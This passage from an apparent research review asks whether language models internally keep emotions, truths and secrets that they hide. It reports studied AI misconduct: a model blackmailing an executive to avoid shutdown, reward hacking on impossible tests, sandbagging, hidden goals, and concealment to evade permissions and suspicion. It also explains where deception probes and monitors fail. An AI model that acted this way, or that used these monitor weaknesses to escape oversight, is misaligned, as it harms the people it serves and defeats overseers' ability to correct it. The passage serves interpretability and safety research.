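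Negation makes blocking harder to identify. If a user writes about *not* feeling an emotion, the emotion's direction fades in the later layers, just as it would if the model were blocking the emotion, but here the user has only said that the emotion is absent. In people, this would be the difference between reading "I'm not angry" and holding back one's own anger.

A test on Dana should therefore include a prompt that says she is *not* furious. If her anger fades at the same depth in that prompt as in the one that tells her to hide it, the fading is not evidence of concealment.

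### A probe for emotions that characters don't show

Local directions might miss a more lasting signal, so Sofroniew and colleagues trained a different kind of probe. They collected dialogues and stories, each with an introduction that names a character's emotion. The character expresses the emotion in some, hides it in others, and talks or writes about something else in the rest. The probe is a single classifier, trained on all of these texts to identify which of 15 emotions the character has, using activations from the character's own words. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

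| What the character does | Did the writer of the text know the emotion? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | Yes | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays another | Yes | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | No | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about people with another emotion | Yes | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | Yes | 82.6% |

The probe must have detected something about the emotion the character was hiding. In the hidden-emotion dialogues, the character always displays a different emotion from the real one, so a probe that recognised only the displayed emotion would have scored zero. The probe did slightly better on hidden emotions than on open ones, but this doesn't mean that hiding an emotion strengthens the internal state, because the two sets of dialogues differ in other ways.

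However, the information may have come from the text. A model wrote the hidden-emotion dialogues with the real emotion in its prompt. Its instructions called for "no hints" of that emotion in the character's words, but models given much the same instruction about a secret word often hinted at it anyway, so the dialogues may also contain hints that a probe could learn.

The neutral conversations avoid this problem. They are existing everyday dialogues with an added introduction that gives one character an emotion, so the emotion couldn't have influenced what he said. Accuracy was about half as high as in the other conditions. This may be because the emotion was irrelevant to the model's task, or because the dialogue contained no hints of it. A words-only classifier would help separate the two explanations.

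Even so, 38.6 per cent is almost six times the rate expected from guessing. If the researchers paired emotions with conversations at random, the probe could only have got this information from the introduction, carried forward by attention. This is arguably the best evidence in the table that an emotion can remain readable while a character talks about something else, though none of the characters in those conversations is trying to hide the emotion.

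Sofroniew and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that the probe reads a lasting emotional state. When they ran it over a large collection of natural documents, it responded very weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

This probe for hidden emotions should have responded to openly emotional passages, not only to passages where no emotion is visible, because the researchers had also trained it on characters who express their emotions openly. The test is also possible to pass. When Hollowell applied a version of it to the ordinary emotion directions in Gemma, their top passages were emotional, and every direction was at least one standard deviation more active on its own stories than on natural text. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because Hollowell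 had built the directions from those same stories.

The experiment also differs from instructed concealment in who hides the emotion. The researchers recorded Sonnet's activations while it read a finished scene about someone hiding an emotion, and it had no instruction to hide anything itself. Dana's prompt asks the model to write the calm words itself.

### Directions for deflected emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues built a second set of directions from the hidden-emotion dialogues alone. They paired each of the 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion and collected 100 dialogues per pair, 21,000 in total. To get the direction for hidden anger, for example, they averaged the activations over all the dialogues in which a character hid anger, then subtracted the average over all the emotions.

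The resulting anger direction responds to people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" when one would expect them to be angry. The desperation direction responds to "No no no, it's just family stuff", from a character who has just been asked if something is wrong. The researchers call these emotion deflection directions. The directions for negative emotions still make words for the hidden emotion more likely, so they carry information about which emotion it is. Those for positive emotions are harder to interpret, perhaps because people seldom have reason to hide happiness.

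The direction for deflected anger overlaps very little with the direction for ordinary anger. It is closer to the directions for emotions that people show instead, such as "docile" and "hurt". To test whether those displayed emotions fully explained the deflection directions, the researchers removed nearly everything these directions shared with the ordinary emotion directions. About 80 per cent of each direction's length remained, and this remainder still favoured words for the hidden emotion and responded to scenes in which someone doesn't show that emotion.

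The overlap they removed was substantial, though. The removed and remaining parts are at right angles, and the remaining part had about 80 per cent of the original length, so the removed part had about 60 per cent (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). Removing 170 dimensions from a random direction in a 5,000-dimensional space would take out a part with only about 18 per cent of its length. Deflected anger is therefore partly a representation of the emotion on display and partly something distinct from it.

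The way the researchers built the directions could also mask a faint trace of ordinary anger. In these dialogues, a character who hides anger never displays it, but characters who hide other emotions sometimes display anger. Subtracting the average therefore also subtracts about a fourteenth of the pattern for displayed anger. If hidden anger activated the ordinary anger direction a fourteenth as strongly as displayed anger does, the subtraction would cancel that activation.

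Steering produced a contrast like the one between suppression and reappraisal in humans. In one scene, David's grandmother has just died and his friend Alice asks how she can help. Without steering, David said that he felt lost. When the researchers added deflected sadness, he said, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone," which sounds like a man hiding his grief. When they instead removed ordinary sadness, he was excited and glad to see Alice, as if he felt no grief.

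Other replies fit this pattern less well. In one scenario, David's wife has been unfaithful, and with deflected anger added he said he was hurt rather than denying his feelings. In another, David owes $30,000, and with ordinary fear removed he still talked about the man threatening to kill him. The paper gives one reply of each kind for four emotions, so it's hard to know how typical these replies are.

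The researchers also looked for deflection in the model's own replies. When users insulted it, for example by calling it completely useless, deflected anger rose during its calm answer, while ordinary anger did not. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbour beating his children, the model did not hold back its negative reaction, and deflected anger stayed low.

When the model answers an insult, the user is plainly angry, and the anger the model represents may be the user's rather than its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* cautions that a model can represent an emotion while attributing it to a user or a character. Sonnet's direction for *another* speaker's anger is close to "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", and its direction for deflected anger is also close to "docile". The model's internal activity may therefore partly reflect how one answers an angry person. Comparing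 the two directions would help settle this.

Some of the other results don't look like hiding. Deflected anger also rose for some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers could not explain. Deflected fear rose when the model worked up to speaking candidly to a user playing its psychotherapist. Deflected desperation rose while it tried word after word in a puzzle and each had the wrong total. "Deflection" describes the clearest examples, but perhaps not everything that activates these directions.

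### Persistence, replacement or recoding?

The model's representation of deflected anger hardly resembles its representation of ordinary anger, which suggests that a hidden emotion doesn't persist in its ordinary form. Replacement explains part of the result, since the model represents the emotion the character displays. It can't explain all of it, because the deflection directions also preserve information about which emotion the character is hiding.

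Recoding fits the geometry best, because the hidden emotion is readable along a new direction. But if the model had only recoded anger, adding that direction should still have the effect of anger. Instead, it mostly makes characters deny or soften what they feel.

The researchers found another sign of this in a blackmail test on an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive who is about to shut it down, is having an affair. In one transcript, Alex drafts a measured email hinting at what it knows. As it writes, the direction for deflected anger is highly active, while the one for ordinary anger is low. But adding deflected-emotion directions had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed Kyle. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions represent the act of deflecting an emotion rather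 than an emotion the model holds inside.

The blackmail result supports this less firmly than it seems. Adding ordinary anger made blackmail more common only up to a point, beyond which the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. So inner anger might not have led to more blackmail. Still, ordinary anger clearly changed the model's behavior, while the deflected emotions barely changed it.

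Overall, the deflection directions seem to represent the fact that someone is hiding an emotion more than the emotion itself. If ordinary anger stayed near baseline and deflected anger was high while the model wrote Dana's polite email, that would be good evidence that the model was representing her concealment. It would not parallel Gross's finding that people felt as much disgust when they hid it as when they simply watched.

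### Can an emotion affect a model without showing?

If an active emotion always appeared in a model's text, expressive suppression would be a poor comparison for that model. Sofroniew and colleagues tested how desperation affected a model's behavior on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the intended problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

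The researchers steered the model with the "desperate" direction at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1, measured as a fraction of the residual stream's usual length. Reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent at −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. The 5 per cent is the rate with desperation reduced, not the model's normal rate. As the strength of "calm" steering increased, reward hacking fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

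One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. Without steering, the model cheated 30 per cent of the time. At a steering strength of +0.05 it always cheated, and at −0.05 it never did. In one transcript with added desperation, the model noticed that most of the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, so it wrote a function that checks a few numbers and then applies a formula. This function would give wrong answers for many other lists. The model's explanation was methodical, and the researchers saw no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion in it.

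How visible the emotion was depended on the direction and the task. Removing calm led to just as much cheating on this task, but the model's output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding desperation at the same strength in one version of the blackmail test raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and the model's reasoning was frantic. Adding up a list may give the model fewer occasions to sound desperate than a scenario in which it has seven minutes to live.

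The calm text in the programming task is therefore not an example of concealment, because the researchers induced the desperation by steering and nobody told the model to hide it. The experiment does show that an emotion direction can change what a model does without adding any emotional language. If the same is true of states that arise without steering, a calm reply is weak evidence of a calm state. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training models not to express emotions could teach the models to mask them.

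Desperation also arose in an unsteered transcript of the same task, increasing as the model's attempts failed and falling once the cheating solution passed.

A transcript from the blackmail test comes closer to expressive suppression. After the researchers removed calm, the model wrote in its private reasoning, "I can't let them see I'm panicking", and planned to act as if it were doing its normal job. Then it sent Kyle an email, partly in capitals, giving him three minutes to stop the shutdown. The model has an intense state and intends to hide it, but the state shows clearly in the email. This is a single transcript and the panic was artificial, but an experiment could test concealment systematically by adding anger, telling the model to stay polite, and measuring how much anger gets into the text.

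### Is it an emotion or a situation?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that these directions may represent the kind of situation the model is in rather than an emotion. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people running out of options, so a direction drawn from them could represent having few options left. On this view, when the model finds a way to cheat, the desperation signal falls because the model now has an option.

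Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, adding more should make the model sound desperate, yet it sounded composed while it cheated. This assumes that an emotion strong enough to affect behaviour must be visible, but people can hide emotions that affect what they do. Peiris's broader point is harder to answer, because steering with a direction that mixes an emotion with its usual situation changes both.

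The reframe prompt could help show whether the "angry" direction tracks Dana's anger or the leak, because it gives her a reason to forgive her landlord while the leak continues. If the direction stays just as active after she has forgiven him, it's tracking the leak.

Peiris proposes a different test, using two episodes that Anthropic describes in its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions. In the other, it deliberately widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Internal features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes, but the report gives no readings for the emotion directions. Peiris predicts that these directions will stay active during the concealment if they track emotions, and become inactive if they track situations.

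The results on deflection undermine this prediction. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote a calm threat, the ordinary direction for anger had little activity, but the direction for deflected anger was active. Low activity in the ordinary emotion directions could therefore mean either that there was no emotion or that the model was representing a hidden one through a deflection direction, so the test would have to measure both kinds of direction.

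## Does a model told to lie or keep a secret still represent the truth?

Facts make a clearer test than emotions because they have a known correct value. Nobody knows how active anger should be while a model writes Dana's email, and the "angry" direction may partly track her situation rather than her anger. But a researcher can check that a model knows Tokyo is in Japan before telling it to lie about that. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly.

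A model can also be told to lie without the prompt revealing the truth. "Do not mention a white bear" mentions the bear, but "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. If the activations separate true statements from false ones while the model lies, the model must have supplied that information itself.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. For instance, a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the character's false belief, so its false reply would not be a lie. True-or-false questions have a further problem. The lie is always the opposite of the truth, so anyone who can read the model's planned answer and knows that it is lying can work out the truth by reversing that answer.

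### Telling a model to answer incorrectly

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models simple statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. One prompt told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, one told it to be deceptive and assess it incorrectly, and a neutral one just asked for "True" or "False". Llama-3.1-8B answered 97 per cent of the affirmative statements correctly with the honest prompt and 10 per cent with the deceptive prompt. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 98 and 16 per cent. Mistral-7B, however, still answered 92 per cent correctly when told to deceive.

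The researchers then examined Llama and Gemma just before each answer. Probes could predict the instructed answer under all three prompts, best at layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, about halfway through each model. To see where honest and deceptive runs diverged, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. In Llama, the largest differences were in layers 10 to 16. The honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features throughout.

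Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the fact and changes only which answer it selects. This may be right, but their probes don't show it, because the probes predicted the answer the model was supposed to give. If the model had replaced "true" with "false" at every layer, a probe could predict that answer just as well. The differences between features don't show it either, because each average covers both true and false statements. Most of the information about truth cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the instruction.

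### Did the lie replace the truth?

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared the direction from false statements to true ones in honest and lying runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite. The same pattern appeared across 156 ways of asking the model to lie.

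It is tempting to conclude that the model has turned its representation of the truth upside down. But the same pattern would appear if the truth stayed where it was and the model added a planned answer to it. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, whatever the model plans to say. The second is *a* if the model plans to answer "True" and −*a* if it plans to answer "False". An honest model has (1, *a*) for a true statement and (−1, −*a*) for a false one, while a lying model has (1, −*a*) and (−1, *a*). Subtracting false from true gives the two directions:

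| Strength of the planned answer, *a* | Direction when honest | Direction when lying | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 6) | (2, −6) | −0.8 |

As the planned answer grows stronger, the directions go from parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, although the number for the truth never changes.

This toy model also shows how a truth probe can fail. When *a* is 3, a probe trained only on honest runs might use the direction (1, 3), which perfectly separates true statements from false ones in those runs. In lying runs, it gives true statements a score of 1 − 9 = −8 and false ones a score of 8, so it gets every statement wrong. A probe that used only the first number would classify statements correctly in both kinds of run.

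*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) found this kind of failure in real models. The prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In one version, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding successful lies until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning its ranking of the two values was almost exactly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. When Jayabahu only instructed Gemma to lie, the AUCs were 0.015 and 1.000.

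The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, so including rivals may not account for all of the improvement. But the probe can't have succeeded just by combining the planned answer with whether the listener was a rival. A higher answer means a higher true value with allies but a lower one with rivals, and a linear probe can't capture both relationships because it has a single weight for the answer. It must have used some other information about the truth.

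That information could have been a copy of the value in the prompt, so Jayabahu also tried omitting the value and making the model work it out from a comparison, such as whether one queue held more items than another. In an instructed Gemma, the probe was no better than chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the answer rather than copied it. However, the models lied less reliably in this version, and in a repeat run Gemma lied to rivals only 55 per cent of the time.

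Together, the two papers suggest that lying adds a planned answer rather than erasing the truth. The added answer isn't specific to deception, because Yang and colleagues saw the same turning directions when a model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view.

### Does the truth still do anything?

If a model's representation of the truth could be read but had no effect on its answers, it would be a poor match for an emotion that someone is holding back. Jayabahu tested this by steering the instructed Gemma along each probe's direction and counting how often it answered rivals truthfully when the true value was 1. The direction that was better for reading the truth had much less effect on the answer, moving this rate only between 37 and 52 per cent, while the direction learned from allies alone moved it between 16 and 93 per cent.

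*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) disabled the second step of five consecutive layers at a time, at tokens with no content of their own. Doing this in the first 15 layers made a model that had been told to lie start telling the truth. It had much less effect when the model was already supposed to be honest. The disabled layers therefore seem to have been blocking the truth. But perhaps the model could no longer process the instruction to lie, in which case it had nothing to block.

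Yang and colleagues traced the change to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Copying those heads' activity from lying runs into honest runs made the model's answers more like lies and also rotated the truth direction. Copying the activity of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that one produces the other.

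These results only partly fit blocking, in the sense used for Dana's anger. Blocking should make the truth fade by the last layer, but in Jayabahu's models the truth was still perfectly readable there. The planned answer seems to outweigh the truth without removing it.

### What do deception probes detect?

A monitor for lies doesn't need access to the truth if it can detect that the model is being deceptive. The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describes how it is trained. The researchers put the same unfinished sentence, such as "The blue whale is the...", after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They stop before the sentence becomes true or false and train the probe to tell which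 instruction preceded the sentence.

The original paper reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999, with the probe catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold for flagging a response using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies in a role-playing test, down from 96 per cent.

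The probe is built to detect a difference between two instructions, not the fact that the model is hiding something. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, compared with 2.5 per cent for the choice of facts and 2.7 per cent for the layer. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But on a test in which models lied about known facts under pressure, the original probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about giving in to pressure had an AUC of 0.697.

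Such probes also tend to flag fiction and role-play, which would be a serious problem for Dana's email because the model is playing a character whether or not she is hiding anything.

An intention to deceive is also hard to separate from the effect of reading a prompt about deception. In a control experiment by Jayabahu, probes distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones even when the replies contained no answer and so couldn't be lies. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, when a model failed to lie, its internal state still resembled that of a lying model along the direction separating the two instructions. The model may have intended to lie and failed, or the resemblance may only reflect the prompt's instruction to lie.

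A prompt that never mentions lying helps to separate these possibilities. Yang and colleagues first trained a classifier on runs with explicit instructions to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. They then had a model play roles such as a salesperson who wants to close a deal, and it sometimes lied without being asked. The classifier was right 68 per cent of the time on the three corresponding groups in this new setting, compared with about a third for guessing. The wording of the instructions can't explain all of that accuracy, although a sales pitch may have other things in common with a lie.

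*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can detect more than a topic or an instruction. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, mostly examples in which an assistant either tells the truth about something earlier in the conversation or contradicts it. They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though earlier training had given that goal to one of them. The probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUC of 0.995, even though the text of the two denials could not have revealed the difference.

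A much simpler method did about as well as the probe across eight models with hidden goals. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. So information about lying affects the probabilities of words the model may never write, as well as the middle layers. Those probabilities are roughly where one would look for a substitute for a person's physiological response.

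### Models trained to guard a secret

A model can keep a secret by declining to answer, whereas lying requires it to give a false answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first had learned a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it without saying it. The second had learned to assume that the user was female, or male in another version, but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed a secret instruction in its prompt, encoded in Base64, but refused to reveal it. One such instruction was to reply with great enthusiasm.

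A smaller model then tried to guess each secret, either from the conversation alone or with the help of readings from inside the model keeping it. The table shows the result for the most helpful type of reading in each case, so the readings look slightly better than they would if the researchers had chosen one type in advance.

| Secret | Ordinary requests: text only | With internal readings | Direct questions: text only | With internal readings |
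|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 42% | 85% | 1% | 4% |
| User's gender | 52% | 85% | 50% | 87% |
| Coded instruction | 24 | 49 | 13 | 52 |

The last row gives a score out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came to the instruction. Random guessing would get gender right half the time.

The readings helped a great deal when the model was giving hints about its word, but hardly at all when it refused to reveal the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, since "I can't tell you" is the right reply whether the word is "gold" or "moon". In that case, the readings help little because the secret is absent, not because the model is blocking it.

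When the secret was the user's gender, by contrast, the guesser did well even when the secret-keeper denied knowing it. This may be because a question about the user's gender brings up what the model is hiding, whereas a question about a secret word doesn't point to any particular word.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much stronger results for the secret word. The researchers had trained the models almost entirely on material about their secrets, which left traces of the secret in the activations no matter what the model was doing. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

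A secret that isn't active may still be retrievable. When the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", the guesser identified the user's gender 95 per cent of the time and scored 96 out of 100 on the coded instruction. It still found the secret word only 4 per cent of the time, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that word. The method worked better when they asked for the word in another language.

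### Secrets in the prompt and secrets in the weights

Dana's prompt contains what she has to hide, whereas a secret learned in training is stored in the model's weights and doesn't appear in any earlier token. Of the secrets in the table, the coded instruction is the closest to Dana's. Its plain meaning doesn't appear in the prompt, so a reading that recovers it shows that the model has decoded the instruction and not just copied it. But this model was also trained to keep the secret, while Dana's model was only instructed to.

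Cooney and colleagues compared the two kinds of secret more directly. In the prompt, they told an ordinary Qwen model whether the user was female or male and instructed it to deny knowing. They also trained versions of the model to do the same without the prompt. To detect lies, they asked the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and applied a probe at the point where it answers yes or no. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

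The detector scored 0.85 with the secret in the prompt. On the trained models, which had various secrets, its median score was only 0.65, compared with 0.81 for ordinary instructed lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.85 on ordinary instructed lies but 0.5 on the gender secret, even when the secret was in the prompt. So a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions may not detect a denial of knowledge.

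Training a model to deny something doesn't guarantee that it believes what it is denying, because it may just have learned a reply. Cooney and colleagues tested this with questions that involve the secret indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. Their best pair of models used the trained gender in 78 per cent of these cases. An earlier model from Cywiński and colleagues, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time. If a detector doesn't flag a denial by that model, the model may not have been lying.

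Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender secrets and above 0.9 for most of the others. Their probes used far more training data and could combine many layers and tokens, so the simpler probes had probably missed information. The researchers also kept only the denials that the model's written reasoning confirmed as lies, which made the test cleaner.

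Results from two of their models suggest that a trained secret is active only in some contexts. One was trained to answer maths questions badly on purpose and to deny doing so. The probe barely detected these lies (AUC 0.63), but the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model doing this. The other secretly promoted a cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to those customers, but only 2 per cent of its denials to users of the free service. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

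A low reading from a deception probe can mean that the model doesn't represent what it is doing as deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two equally hostile models. In the middle layers, a probe for dangerous intent scored one of them, which the paper calls the Fanatic, close to an honest model. According to the paper, the Fanatic lacks the internal conflict that such probes detect.

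## Can reframing or training change the state itself?

A model that lies about where Tokyo is can still represent the truth, because reframing doesn't change the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. Anger, however, depends on how a person judges what happened. A model could reappraise Dana's situation only if it represented judgements such as whether her landlord is to blame, and if changing those judgements also changed the emotion.

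### The judgements behind an emotion

Psychologists call these judgements appraisals. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for them in ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events. Each writer had named the emotion they felt and rated the event on 23 appraisals. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt pride and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, how far someone else was responsible.

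The models read each account and picked one of 13 emotions. Their choices matched the writer's at least about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for human readers. Tak and colleagues then studied only the accounts that a model had got right.

In all ten models, the emotion became readable by the middle layers and changed little afterwards. The researchers used Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, to test whether changing an appraisal would change the emotion. They used a probe to find a direction for each appraisal, then added or subtracted activity along that direction at layer 9 of 16.

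Appraisals tend to overlap, so the researchers first removed whatever each direction shared with the others. For example, if the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the one for other-agency is (−0.6, 0.8), adding other-agency would also make the event seem less pleasant. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.8), which changes other-agency without changing pleasantness.

| Change at layer 9 | Emotions the model named more often |
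|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy, pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt, anger |
| More other-agency | Anger |
| Less other-agency | Guilt |
| Less pleasant and more other-agency | Anger |

These are mostly the changes that appraisal theory predicts. The paper is inconsistent about what happens when an event becomes more pleasant and someone else becomes more responsible for it. The main text reports more pride, but the figure caption reports more joy. Joy makes more sense, because people are usually proud of things they did themselves.

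The result for less other-agency suggests that a reframing that only stops Dana blaming the landlord might not calm her. She might blame herself instead, perhaps for not calling a plumber, and her anger would turn into guilt.

The same changes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. Reappraisal would require roughly this pattern, because the judgement has to change before the emotion has settled. But Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals might only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or might follow from them. They removed the overlap between different appraisals, but not between appraisals and emotions. If the direction for pleasantness points partly towards joy, adding pleasantness also adds some joy directly.

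The emotions in this experiment also belong to the people who wrote the accounts. The model inferred how a baker felt about a cobbler, which doesn't show that its reaction to its own situation would change if it judged that situation differently. The method is still useful for Dana's case, where the model also attributes an emotion to a character, because a reading of how the model represents the landlord's responsibility could help distinguish reappraisal from a change in tone alone.

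Gross, whose definitions of suppression and reappraisal are used throughout the human research, has since written about language models. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluates situations in a way somewhat like human appraisal. But they argue that an emotion also reorganises how a person thinks. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see nothing comparable in Claude. On their view, a model that replaces "angry" with "sympathetic" has changed which concept it represents, while much more changes when a person calms down.

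They are right that a transformer runs the same layers for every token. Their claim that its attention does not narrow is less certain because, by their own account, the original study measured only what Claude produced. What a model attends to depends on its residual stream, so an emotion direction in that stream could change its attention. Researchers could test this by adding a fear direction and recording where the model attends.

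### Calming GPT-4

The best-known attempt to calm a language model measured its state only through its answers to a questionnaire. Between November 2023 and March 2024, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 questions psychologists use to measure a person's current anxiety (*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*). Scores run from 20 to 80, and anything above 44 counts as high anxiety in people.

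GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average with no other text in the prompt. After a first-person story about a trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush, it scored 67.8. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, it scored 44.4. (One column's mean in the paper is wrong, and the individual scores average 45.3.) Neutral texts raised the score less than the trauma stories and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises.

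Ben-Zion and colleagues kept the trauma story in the prompt throughout and asked GPT-4 each question separately, including the texts each time. GPT-4 may simply have answered as the narrator of those texts would. The researchers use "anxiety" metaphorically and did not measure anything inside the model.

The relaxation exercise is not reappraisal either, because it describes a sunset or draws attention to the body without reinterpreting the ambush. In the process model, this is closer to distraction. It also worked poorly for the most distressing story, a military one, where the score was still 70 after the sunset exercise.

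Later work gives more reason to doubt such scores. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models hold 100 conversations each and asked them after every reply to rate states such as happiness from 0 to 9. The researchers also trained probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity, and read them before and after each question. Where rating and probe were significantly related, the probe explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6 per cent when read after it.

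The question itself moved the probe readings by about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with readings taken after the user's next ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their own happiness rose while the happiness probe's readings fell.

The ratings carried some information, because steering along a probe's direction usually changed the matching rating as expected. But they mostly reflected the model's state after someone asked for a rating. Martorell and Bianchi did not test GPT-4 or use trauma stories, which might produce a change large enough to persist after the question. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that framing alone can shift the self-reports of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5. So the fall from 67.8 to 44.4 shows that a soothing text changes GPT-4's answers,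 but not whether it changes anything else.

### Reassuring and retraining Gemma

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied a model that shows distress without being asked to role-play. They gave models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. By the eighth turn, Gemma 3 27B averaged 5.5, and some of its replies became strings of apologies, capital letters and sad faces. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion, compared with under 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

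The researchers first tried reassuring Gemma by telling it that it was naturally calm and didn't take difficult puzzles personally. They also added encouragement to each rejection, such as "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins". In three-turn conversations, the average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, though 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more.

Telling Gemma that both outcomes are wins is a reappraisal in Gross's sense, because it changes what failing to find a solution means. Telling it that it is calm is closer to assigning it a personality. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two instructions. The internal readings in the paper compare Gemma before and after training, not with and without reassurance.

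For the training, the researchers kept the calmest replies and deleted the reassurance from the prompts. They paired 280 of these with frustrated replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. Across all tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more dropped from 35 to 0.3 per cent, with no loss of ability in maths or reasoning. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies, without frustrated ones for contrast, did not reduce frustration.

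The preferred replies were only relatively calm. One told the user "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase" and still scored 0.

Training only layers 30 to 35 of Gemma worked almost as well as training the whole model, whereas training only the last 20 layers did little. This suggests that training did more than teach Gemma to hide its frustration, since changes to the last layers should have been enough for that.

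Soligo and colleagues also measured emotion in the middle layers. They applied the model's final prediction step there and compared the scores for about 1,200 emotion words with those from ordinary conversations. In frustrated conversations, scores for negative emotions reached about 1.5 standard deviations above average in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one. For one long conversation, they ran both models over the same text, so different wording can't explain the retrained model's lower scores there.

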